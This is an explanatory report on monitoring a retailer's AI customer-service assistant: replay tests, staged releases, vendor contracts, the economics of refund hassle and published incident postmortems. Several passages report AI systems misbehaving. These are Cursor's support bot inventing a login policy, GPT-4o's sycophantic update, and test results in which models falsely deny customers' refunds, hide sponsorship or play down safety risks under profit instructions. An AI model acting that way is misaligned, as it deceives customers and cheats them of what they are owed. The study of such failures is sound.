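| Past 14 days, nothing sent back | 50 | The same, urgently, because some will have given up |
| Sent the item back and the warehouse refused it | 8 | A refund, the postage, and a call or email from an employee |
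| Sent the item back within 14 days | 12 | Nothing, once staff have checked that the refund arrived |

The simplest remedy is to honour the 30 days for everyone, whether or not the law requires it. A message that only corrected the deadline would not help the 50 customers whose 14 days have already passed. If a third of the 130 customers who still have their purchases return a $60 lamp, the refunds will come to about $2,600, and the retailer will get the lamps back. Working out who had relied on the wrong answer would probably cost the retailer more.

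The email should tell the customer what the assistant got wrong and give her new deadline as a date. She shouldn't have to reply, prove anything or explain herself to the same assistant. Staff also have to mark the 130 orders in the warehouse system, or the warehouse will refuse the returns anyway. A month later, someone should check how many of the 150 received what they were due.

Some customers will have asked before buying and without logging in, so the retailer can't identify them. To include them, it could accept returns for 30 days from anyone who ordered during the nine days. Anthropic chose a similarly broad remedy in April 2026, after three faults in its programming assistant Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* announced that the company was resetting usage limits for all subscribers, so nobody had to show that the faults had affected them.

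Finally, staff remove the personal details from a few of the 150 conversations, attach the correct answer to each and add them to the saved tests. They also record when the fault began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped. The retailer took nine days to notice the fault and perhaps an hour to stop it, so faster detection would have helped customers far more than a faster response.

### How Cursor handled an invented policy

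Cursor is an AI-powered code editor made by Anysphere. In April 2025, it logged some users out when they switched between machines. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam", an AI system. The email described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*, but Cursor had no such policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

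A user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and other readers took it as official confirmation. Several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit three hours after the original post. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, reports that co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The company also fixed the logouts. They seem to have come from unwanted sessions created on slow connections by a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which events happen.

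Once the false answer was public, Cursor responded quickly and corrected both the technical fault and the bot's claim. Its follow-up with affected customers was weaker. Several customers had received the false explanation, but Truell, as quoted by Slashdot and Goldman, mentioned a refund for one developer and no search for the others. The company could presumably have searched its support emails for every reply about logouts and written to each recipient. A customer who had cancelled quietly and didn't read Reddit might never have learned that the policy was false.

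The bot's answer also concealed a real bug, because it told customers who reported the logouts that they were intentional. The retailer can look for similar cases by searching for conversations in which the assistant described a problem as normal, then checking the explanation against its written policies. It can't count on customers to spot these errors, since lamp buyers are less likely than programmers to compare support emails on a forum.

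### Keeping documents, instructions and permissions current

Most upkeep consists of small jobs that people forget unless someone is responsible for them. Every document and setting that the assistant depends on should have a named owner, a deputy and a date by which the owner must confirm or replace it.

| Item | Owner | Review | If the date passes without a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | Head of returns | Every three months, and on the day of any change | The assistant stops using the page and hands over returns questions |
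| Holiday delivery dates | Warehouse manager | Expires on 27 December | The software deletes the page |
| Instructions | Customer service manager | Every three months | Nobody may add a new rule |
| Refund tool and its $100 limit | Finance manager | Every six months | The limit falls to $25 |
| Model version | Customer service manager | Monthly check of the supplier's notices | The head of customer service takes over the check |

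The person who decides a policy should own the document that describes it, because she is the first to know when the policy changes. She should get a reminder two weeks before the document's expiry date, or it could disappear while she is on holiday even though it is still correct.

An expiry date alone wouldn't have prevented the fault with the returns page. If the next review had been six weeks away, customers would have received wrong answers until then. Using a single copy of the policy for both the website and the assistant is safer. If the software doesn't allow this, a simple program can compare the website's text with the assistant's every night and alert the owner when they differ.

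Reviewing the instructions includes deleting rules as well as adding them. Anthropic now removes lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time to measure what each contributes, a method called ablation. A retailer with 60 rules and 500 saved conversations would need 30,000 test replies to try this, which is fewer than the conversations its assistant handles in a month. Many effects will be too small to distinguish from chance, but a rule that makes no visible difference and that nobody can explain is a good candidate for deletion.

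The owner compares the assistant's permissions with what it has done, and may find that a tool for a summer discount is still active in November. The owner should raise or lower the refund limit according to the error rates in the samples that people have read.

### When a supplier retires a model

Suppliers set some maintenance deadlines. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which presents a framework that a company has used on its own products, reports that suppliers have withdrawn proprietary models roughly every 12 months. The company has to find a replacement model for each affected product before the supplier withdraws the old one.

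*When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that in about 80% of real migrations, developers replaced a retired model only once it no longer worked. The share was higher when the supplier had given less notice, and the failures were often quiet. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, so a business with paying customers would probably do better. But a team that waits for the shutdown can lose a few days of service, and it can no longer run the old model beside the new one to compare their answers or go back if the new one is worse.

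Replacing a model is easier than a first launch in one respect, as *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* points out, because the old model provides a benchmark for acceptable quality. But staff wrote the instructions for the old model, and if they test a new one with those instructions unchanged, they may reject it for faults that a few edits would fix. The main constraints on the choice of new model are quality for existing customers, speed in every region the product serves, and cost.

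*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure for moving to a new model. Staff run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the instructions for the tasks that fail, and repeat until all of them pass. They then run a wider set of tasks drawn from the current workload. If any of these fail, they add them to the test tasks and start again. At the company Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks, though some of the saving may have come from practice.

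A retailer facing its first migration should therefore start at least three months before the shutdown date, allowing two months for this work and at least one for a gradual release. If a vendor chooses the model, the retailer may get no advance notice of a change, as when Intercom moved Fin to its own model and announced it a week later. The contract should require notice early enough for the retailer to run its own tests.

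### Replay tests

A replay test runs saved conversations through a changed system to see which answers get better or worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set of cases covering core tasks and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model, the instructions, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The test checks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of personal details, and allows the wording to differ from the old replies. Staff then accept the update or return to the previous version.

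Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 500 saved conversations, with personal details removed and payments simulated. The current version passes 470 (94%), and a new version passes 462 (92.4%).

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 450 | 20 | 470 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 462 | 38 | 500 |

The 468 conversations on which the versions agree reveal nothing about which is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a test, an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, that uses only the disagreements. The new version is less accurate than the old one if more than half of all disagreements would go against it in the long run. Here 20 of 32 do. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 20 or more going against the new version would be

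P(X ≥ 20) ≈ 0.11, where X is the number of heads in 32 tosses

A result this bad would therefore occur about one time in nine even if the new version were no worse. Under the usual 5% standard, the retailer would need at least 22 of the 32 to go against the new version before concluding that it is less accurate. But the test doesn't prove that the new version is as good. It also gives every conversation the same weight, whether the error concerns gift wrapping or an injury.

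Staff should therefore rerun the 32 conversations whose results changed, five times on each version, because some will have changed by chance. They should then read the 20 newly wrong answers. Suppose nine of the 20 vary from run to run on both versions. In another five, the new answer is correct, but the AI grader marked it wrong because the wording was unfamiliar. In the last six, the new version wrongly refuses a refund when the customer mentions the damage only in her second message. Most of the 12 newly right answers concern delivery estimates and discount codes.

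The retailer shouldn't release this version until it has corrected the fault, because many customers describe the damage only when the assistant asks. Six wrong refusals of this kind would justify waiting even if the totals had been reversed, with 20 newly right answers and 12 newly wrong.

Replay tests are less reliable in longer conversations because the customer's saved messages were replies to the old version. If the new version asks for a photograph instead of an order number, the customer's next message no longer fits. Testers can give the new version the conversation up to a certain point and judge only its next reply. They can also have a language model play the customer, which keeps the conversation coherent but makes the customer less realistic. The saved answers also need owners and dates. If the returns period changes from 30 days and the saved answers aren't updated, a version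 that still gives the old period would score higher.

### Turning live conversations into tests

*Evidence-in-the-Loop*, published in July 2026, describes how a customer service team in finance builds its tests from live traffic. Traces from that traffic go into review queues, where people and software work out what failed, and into replay sets, which the team uses to check each correction before adding it to the system. Traces never change the live system directly.

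The repair depends on what failed. If the search missed the right help article, the team improves the article or the way the software rephrases the customer's question. If the search found the article but ranked it too low, the team uses the conversation as a training example for the program that ranks the results. If a business rule misled the assistant, the team edits the rule. If the model made the wrong final choice, the team uses that choice as an example when training the model.

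Employees create many of the labels during handovers. The employee who takes over a conversation sees the customer's question, the assistant's attempted answer and up to 50 help articles that the search found, and marks the article that would have solved the problem. This adds little work, since she has to find the answer anyway. But these labels come only from conversations that reached an employee, so they miss customers who believed a wrong answer or left without asking for help. A retailer that copies this method should add the errors from its random samples.

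The diagnosis also showed the team that replacing the language model that chose the final answer was not worth the money, because doing so changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team improved the ranking instead, because among 309 past questions, the right article was in the top 50 search results 97% of the time but came first only 56% of the time.

It then tested its changes on 200 conversations that it had kept out of all training:

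| Version | Conversations in which every reply was right |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% |
| Better ranking | 88.5% |
| Retrained decision model | 90.5% |
| Both changes | 92.5% |

The better ranking gained only four conversations. Even if it made none of the others worse, four changes would all go in the right direction by chance one time in 16. The team doesn't claim statistical significance for any of these figures, though the combined gain of 12 conversations is harder to attribute to chance. The team was sensible to keep these 200 conversations separate from those it used to develop its instructions. It had earlier edited the instructions over three rounds while checking them against another 200 conversations, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 83.5%. It treats that gain as a development result, because instructions adjusted to fit particular conversations will do well on them.

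After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations from each system and rated 89.5% of the new system's accurate, compared with 79.0% of the older one's. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but customers reached the two systems by different routes, so part of it could be because the new system got easier questions. The team hasn't finished labelling whether the system asked clarifying questions and handed customers over when it should have. The results come from one financial service and may not apply to a shop.

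### Releasing a new version in stages

A version that passes the replay test should still reach customers gradually. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often released their systems to their own employees first, because errors there did less damage and people could watch more closely. The retailer could let employees use a new version for a week, then give it to 5% of customers for two weeks, 25% for another two, and finally everyone. A program assigns customers at random and keeps each one on the same version, so their answers don't change halfway through a claim.

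Suppose the new version doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. If all customers received it at once, about 184 more would get a wrong answer each week. If only 5% received it, about nine more would, but the retailer would have less evidence. Those customers hold about 460 conversations a week, and staff would have to read nearly all of them to match the usual weekly sample of 400. They would then have about a two-in-three chance of raising an alarm within the two weeks. All high-stakes conversations are worth reading at this stage, since there are only about 23 a week.

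Each stage of the release has to last longer than the slowest measure takes to produce a result. The retailer counts repeat contacts within seven days, and customers wait up to five working days for refunds, so a two-day trial could reveal a crash but not an unpaid refund. Before the first stage, someone should write down which results will stop the release and who will stop it. The old version must stay ready for use until the last stage ends, which is another reason to start well before a supplier's shutdown date.

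### Updates that passed their checks

Even developers with far larger test programs than the retailer's have released updates that made their products worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

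OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the version came to be released. Results looked good in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the trial users liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

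The user trial was also a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. A model that had learned to please users was likely to score well whether or not its answers were good for them. The retailer would make the same mistake if it adjusted its assistant to raise the satisfaction score and then used that score to decide whether the change worked.

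OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. A retailer could adopt a simple form of this rule, in which any reviewer who has read the new version's conversations can delay the release until the manager answers their objection in writing.

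Anthropic took a long time to find three faults in 2025 because they affected only some requests and the symptoms varied. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first fault to 5 August, when the company's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

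Users had been reporting worse answers from Claude since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and releasing changes to small groups first didn't reveal it either. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic corrected the first fault on 4 September and undid the last of the faulty changes on 12 September. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

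These answers got worse without any change to the configuration or the model version, which is worrying for a deployer. A retailer using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic and sending 200 test questions a week would have reached a misrouted server once or twice a week in mid-August, too seldom to notice. Misrouting also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic posted updates on its public status page while it investigated, and *Model output quality* (2025) shows that on 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second issue. The retailer should keep such notices in the same log as its own changes, so that it can match a rise in errors with a supplier's fault and run a look-back for the right dates.

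The Claude Code faults of 2026 followed a similar course. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic reports that the second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by its own staff. The third passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests run during the investigation showed a 3% drop in performance.

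Many of the company's employees used a different version from the public one, which made the second fault harder for them to notice, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It also plans broader tests for every change to the instructions, gradual releases, and soak periods, in which a change stays at one stage for a set time even if nothing seems wrong. The retailer's employees should similarly test the assistant through the public website, not only through a staff page.

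OpenAI's fault reached everyone within two days and lasted less than a week. The Claude faults affected different users at different times, and some affected customers for about a month. The retailer's faults will more often resemble the Claude faults, because an error about damaged lamps affects only the customers who ask about them. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and the accounts cover only faults that someone found.

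### A planned end for the system

The retailer should decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw the assistant. It could set a limit on the error rate in high-stakes conversations and withdraw the assistant if corrections don't bring the rate below that limit within three months. It could also withdraw the assistant if the vendor closes the product, if each solved problem costs more than it would with employees, or if nobody has time to read the samples. New York City had no evident limit of this kind, and its business chatbot stayed online for more than 22 months after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice.

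Stopping the assistant is harder if the retailer has let its other channels shrink. Handling 40,000 conversations a month at eight minutes each would take about 5,300 hours, the work of some 32 full-time employees. So the retailer needs another assistant, simple forms for common requests, or enough time to hire people. It should review this plan every year, while it still has employees who know how to do the work.

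On the final day, the assistant stops accepting new conversations, and employees take over the open ones along with any unfulfilled promises it made. They compare confirmed refunds with payments one last time. Before the vendor closes the account, the retailer exports the decision records, which it keeps for two years because a customer may discover months later that an answer was wrong. The vendor then deletes its copies. Someone also has to revoke the assistant's access to the order and payment systems, since a person could still use a forgotten password to issue refunds.

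## What deployers gain and lose by monitoring

When the retailer searched for everyone its old returns page had misled, it took on about $2,600 in refunds. If it had waited for complaints, it would have heard from four or five customers and paid them no more than $300. The search was right, but a manager who looked only at the accounts might decide against the next one.

### A month of monitoring in dollars

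When the retailer corrects hidden failures, fewer customers come back to argue, some who would have left stay, and the assistant issues fewer refunds by mistake. The retailer may also avoid a lawsuit or a fine, though these are too rare to include in a monthly account. It has to pay for reviewers, computing and repairs, and for refunds it would otherwise not have given.

The table is based on the assumption that monitoring prevents half of the 800 wrong answers a month. The review hours and wages match earlier examples, and the other figures are invented.

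| Item | Assumption | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 100 hours at $30 | −$3,000 |
| AI grader | 40,000 conversations at 2 cents | −$800 |
| Correcting documents, rules and tools | Staff time | −$1,000 |
| Repeat contacts avoided | 120 at $6 | +$720 |
| Mistaken refunds avoided | 50 at $60 | +$3,000 |
| Customers kept | 20 of the 400, each worth $200 in future profit | +$4,000 |
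| Result before refunds owed | | +$2,920 |
| Refunds the assistant would have wrongly refused | 100 at $60 | −$6,000 |
| Final result | | −$3,080 |

Monitoring earns the retailer almost $3,000 a month before counting refunds, but the retailer loses slightly more than that once they are included. The retailer owed the $6,000 in refunds whether or not anyone noticed, so they aren't a true cost of monitoring. But because nobody had recorded the debt, it looks like an expense that the reviewers caused.

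The result also depends on how many customers a wrong answer drives away. The table assumes 5% of the 400. At 9%, monitoring would pay for itself even with the refunds included. To find out which is closer, the retailer could compare how many misadvised customers and how many other customers order again within six months. If 35% of misadvised customers and 40% of the others reorder, it needs about 1,500 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Its stratified sample found 18 errors in a month, so collecting 1,500 that way would take about seven years. Staff could find them in under three months by reading everything the grader flags, but that would take about 860 hours.

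Deployers pay for monitoring every month in wages and invoices, but its largest benefit is almost impossible to see. Fortune (2024) describes the same difficulty with customer care in general, whose effect on revenue is hard to measure. The article compares customer care to trash collection, which nobody moves to a neighbourhood for, though people may leave if it stops. If this is right, a deployer gains little from reducing its error rate from 2% to 1%, and may notice the value of good answers only once service is bad enough to drive people away.

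Finding a fault also makes it harder for the deployer to justify doing nothing. Before the look-back, the retailer could honestly say that it didn't know which customers the returns page had misled. Afterwards it has a list of 150 names, and if it did nothing, it would have to defend that decision to those customers and possibly to a court. A manager who dreads being in that position can avoid it by not looking for faults.

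### How a firm can profit from hassle

Some firms may even benefit from making refunds hard to get. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, modelled customer service with two or more levels of staff. First-level employees can offer only limited compensation, so a customer who wants more has to spend extra time and trouble taking her claim to a manager. Their main result is that this structure can raise profit, because it screens out false claims and discourages customers with genuine but less severe ones.

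*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a plain-language account of the research, draws on interviews with call-centre managers. At one Indian call centre for a seller of language-learning products, first-level employees could look up an order or offer a replacement, but they were not allowed to refund any money. Customers who insisted on a refund had to phone the company's US headquarters during business hours.

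A much simpler model than Dukes and Zhu's is enough to show the effect. A firm owes each of 1,000 customers $50. Their hassle costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and a customer claims only if the refund is worth more to her than the hassle:

share who give up = 1 − refund / highest hassle cost = 1 − 50/100 = 50%

The firm pays 500 customers and keeps $25,000 that it owed the others. The 500 who claim spend an average of $25 worth of time and trouble each, or $12,500 in all. Customers as a group therefore lose $37,500 so that the firm can keep $25,000.

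If each customer would have brought $200 in future profit, the gain vanishes once 125 of the 500 who gave up take their business elsewhere (125 × $200 = $25,000). In general:

break-even departure rate = refund / future profit per customer = 50/200 = 25%

| Refund owed | Highest hassle cost | Customers who give up | Firm keeps | Break-even departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | 500 | $25,000 | 25% |
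| $50 | $200 | 750 | $37,500 | 25% |
| $50 | $60 | 167 | $8,300 | 25% |
| $15 | $100 | 850 | $12,750 | 7.5% |

Making the process more tiresome increases the firm's gain without changing the break-even rate, so a firm that profits from some hassle has a reason to add more. However, the calculation overstates the firm's gain, because customers who fight for their refund and win may also leave. If 10% of them do, the firm loses another $10,000 and the break-even rate drops from 25% to 15%.

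Hidden failures are an extreme case of the model. A customer who doesn't know she is entitled to a refund won't claim it, however easy the form is. She also won't leave in anger, so the firm keeps her money and her future business.

AI can increase or reduce the hassle customers face. When a call centre wastes a customer's time, it also uses an employee's paid time, which gives the firm some reason to deal with the customer quickly. An AI assistant can prolong a conversation without resolving the problem for a few cents. But the retailer's assistant can also refund a cracked lamp within a minute at midnight, because the retailer authorised it to give refunds of up to $100. Without that authority, and with the rest of its configuration unchanged, the assistant would be doing the work of the Indian call centre's first-level staff.

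Customers may soon have software that pursues claims for them. On 17 November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant that handles such chores through WhatsApp and iMessage, though so far there is only a waiting list. If assistants like this reduced the highest hassle cost to $50, every customer in the example would claim, and the firm would gain nothing from making claims difficult.

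Hassle is also harder on some people than others. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites research suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs and would therefore receive smaller refunds on average. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, younger people find it easier to get through the process. In the simple model, doubling the highest hassle cost for one group raises the share of that group who give up from half to three quarters, even if the firm applies the same rules to everyone.

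Firms have a legitimate reason to impose some hassle, because it can deter false claims. In Dukes and Zhu's example, a shop asks a customer to bring in a defective laptop, which stops a liar who doesn't have one. That requirement mainly affects dishonest claims, whereas a 40-minute queue deters honest customers just as much. If another 200 people made false $50 claims in the example above, general hassle would stop half of them and save the firm $5,000, but it would still keep $25,000 from customers who were owed it. Asking for a photograph of the lamp and checking the order would screen out false claims with far less trouble for honest customers.

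### What competition and reputation can correct

A firm that treats customers badly should lose them to competitors that treat them better. This pressure is strongest on businesses like the retailer, whose customers can find another lamp shop in seconds. Bad reviews increase it. If every customer who leaves also deters one other person, the break-even rate in the example falls from 25% to 12.5%. Yi Zhu himself told the Star Tribune that companies that prioritize service are typically trying to gain market share.

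Better service can also be more profitable when a firm adds AI. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a firm that chooses how far to train a chatbot, how many people to employ and when to pass a request to a specialist. Depending on wages and training costs, the firm can profit most by using only people, only a chatbot, or both. Adding a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce staff, and can make it worthwhile for employees to give better service.

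That conclusion depends on assumptions that often fail for refunds. The model assumes that customers can see how well each channel performs before they choose one, that nobody gives up once an employee has accepted their request, and that the firm earns money each time it resolves a request. But resolving a refund request costs the firm money, and customers can't compare shops by errors they don't notice.

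The best-known company to bring back human agents is Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later firm. In 2024 it said that its AI agent did the work of 700 customer service employees. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting human agents again, but only as freelancers, and a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first".

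OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski disputed headlines calling this a retreat and said AI was taking on more of the work. By the third quarter of 2025, he said the AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna thus added people for some customers while giving AI a larger share of the total work. Its experience supports the view that poor quality can worry a company enough to change course, but Klarna doesn't seem to have concluded that replacing staff was a mistake overall.

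Other employers have also rehired. Ford announced in June that it had recruited or promoted 350 experienced engineers because its AI quality-control tools had disappointed, though it still credited AI with part of its quality gains (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). A carmaker pays for warranty repairs on many of the defects it misses, so it has a stronger reason to find them than a shop has to find refunds it wrongly refused. Bussewitz adds that nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) mentions studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. These figures cover all kinds of work, and a company can regret replacing workers because of delays or complaints without ever having looked for hidden failures.

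Direct evidence on whether customers leave is weak. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites United Airlines, which stayed highly profitable and lost no noticeable market share after a 2017 video showed a passenger being violently removed. That is one company in an industry where many travellers have little choice. The same article notes that people are most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone providers, which often have few competitors. Anthony Dukes told Financial History (2024) that in such markets, one company's move to chatbots gives the others an incentive to follow. A public body may have no competitors. For example, a shop owner who distrusted New York's business chatbot couldn't take her questions to another city government.

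Evidence on AI service quality also suggests that customers can be dissatisfied without it showing up in a company's accounts. If Alibaba had counted only repeat contacts in the Taobao experiment, it would have missed the low ratings customers gave to AI chats that no human agent took over. Where customers have alternatives, competition probably gives companies a reason to avoid long waits and rude or useless replies. It gives them much less reason to avoid confident wrong answers, because customers have to recognise an error before they can leave over it.

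### What practitioners report about incentives

People who build and run AI systems describe similar pressures. One workshop participant complained to Rao and colleagues that developers and deployers face few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Another said vendors need their clients' support to build monitoring features, since clients otherwise have no incentive to pay for them. Participants also described a culture of moving fast even where mistakes have serious consequences, and approval processes that can delay a field study by months.

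Participants told the researchers that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that those without enough AI experts risk blind spots and overconfidence. They also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. At the retailer, this would mean studying the vendor's dashboard because it is already there. One participant observed that some parties have a reason not to share what monitoring finds when it is "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information".

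Pan and colleagues asked practitioners why they had built AI agents. The 66 who answered could choose as many reasons as they liked. Higher productivity was the most common, at 80%, followed by fewer hours of human work at 72%. Only 12% chose reducing risk. The researchers' explanation is that teams can easily compare how long a task takes with and without an agent, while a reduction in risk takes much longer to demonstrate.

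The question behind the 12% figure was about the agent's purpose, and many of the systems served employees, so the figure doesn't show that everyone else ignores risk. But the purpose affects what a team measures later. A manager who won approval for the assistant by promising to save 2,000 staff hours will have to report on those hours every quarter, but nobody will ask her how many refunds it wrongly refused unless someone has made counting them part of her job.

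### How vendor contracts divide evidence and blame

A deployer that wants to monitor its system may not have the evidence it needs. Participants in the NIST workshops described poor visibility into applications from outside suppliers. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that model developers, in turn, don't know how businesses use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. A supplier's activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business clients can also prevent sharing.

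The $60 refund failed because the request contained a dollar sign. The retailer can see that the customer never got her money, but the malformed request is in the trace, which the vendor may hold. If the same fault affects 50 of the vendor's other clients, only the vendor can discover the pattern, and it has little reason to publicise a defect in its own product.

In software contracts, vendors commonly disclaim responsibility for wrong output and cap their liability, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. At Fin's price, the retailer would pay about $309,000 a year, so a cap at that level would easily cover a few thousand dollars in refunds. But the retailer would first have to prove that the vendor's software caused the loss, and may need the vendor's records to do so. The vendor can reply that the retailer's documents were out of date or its instructions unclear.

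Most of the loss from a fault falls on customers, who aren't party to the contract between the retailer and the vendor. If the retailer doesn't compensate them, it has no loss to claim from the vendor, so both companies can leave the fault unfixed at no cost.

### What model developers let deployers do

Model developers also set rules for deployers, and some of these protect customers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between limiting what Claude does for people and turning it against them. Applied to the retailer, its main rules look like this:

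| The retailer may instruct Claude to | It may not have Claude |
|---|---|
| Discuss only orders and returns | Conceal that it can't help with a problem, which would stop the customer looking elsewhere |
| Use another name and keep its instructions confidential | Deny being an AI to a customer who sincerely asks |
| Leave refund decisions to employees | Deceive her about a refund in a way that harms her |
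| Avoid giving safety advice in general | Withhold basic safety information when someone's life is at risk |

A rule against deception is harder to apply when an assistant offers a customer a voucher for a cracked lamp and never mentions the option of a refund, because everything it says may be true and a shop is normally free to decide what to offer first. A deployer that wants to avoid coming close to deception can instruct the assistant to name every remedy the customer is entitled to.

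OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has also given deployers considerable control. In an early version, a model followed OpenAI's own instructions first, then the deployer's, then the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) examined that version and warned that a company's secret instructions could conflict with the user's and breach the duty of loyalty, which legally requires an agent to act in the interest of the person it represents. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

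The loyalty argument is strongest for a personal assistant that books travel or negotiates for its user. The retailer's assistant represents the retailer. Customers don't expect a shop's employee to recommend a competitor, but they do expect the employee not to lie about the returns policy. A few limits that no deployer can override are therefore more useful for customer service than a general duty of loyalty.

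### Tests of models with conflicting interests

Models may not keep to such limits. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents in eight fields, including retail refunds, airline refunds and billing disputes. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. The researchers scored a conversation only if the model had answered correctly, so ignorance couldn't explain a later false denial.

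In one version of the test, the agent received a private business objective that favoured denying the customer's claim, but no instruction to lie. In another, it received instructions to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The table shows how often six of the models made a false statement, averaged over customers with low, medium and high initial trust in the agent.

| Model | Business objective only | Instructed to deny |
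|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the averages were about 25% and 69%. Anthropic's two models differed sharply under the false instruction, so a deployer can't infer a model's behaviour from its developer's published rules. MiniMax-M2.7 was mostly honest unless instructed not to be. With a model like that, the main protection for customers is whoever reads and approves the deployer's instructions.

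Most of the false claims outside debt collection involved an invented or misstated policy, and the simulated customers could look up the real one. Among the 11 models that lied most under the business objective alone, customers who began with little trust detected 72% of the lies, compared with 32% for those who began with high trust. Real customers may check less often. The test used simulated customers and yes-or-no entitlements in English, and a language model identified the lies, so the test can't show how often deployed assistants deceive people.

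Conflicts of interest can also affect what a model recommends. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models advise customers on flights under instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 models recommended it more than half the time. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time when details in the request suggested a well-off customer and 49% when they suggested a disadvantaged one. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it only 28% of the time, but in another test it failed 98% of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one test of honesty will do well on others.

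Customers can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four short additions to the customer's message. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But few customers will know they need to add anything, and asking for a table can't help someone whose assistant withholds a refund.

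Business objectives can distort monitoring as well as service. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on internal company documents with ambiguous signs of a safety problem, such as a rising number of workplace incidents. Adding an instruction to maximise profitability reduced the share of reports that recommended telling the board from 74% to 61%. The models also rated the same problems as less severe. In a further test on four models, an instruction to maximise efficiency had a similar effect on how often they dismissed a risk, while an objective focused only on safety had almost none. The results varied widely between models, and three of the eight barely changed under the profit instruction.

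These were company documents, not customer chats, but the retailer could easily make the same mistake with its AI grader. If someone copies the assistant's instructions into the grader, including a line about protecting margins, the grader may start approving refusals that were wrong. The grader's instructions should contain only the criteria and the evidence. The retailer can check for this by grading the same 200 old conversations with and without the line about margins and comparing the verdicts.

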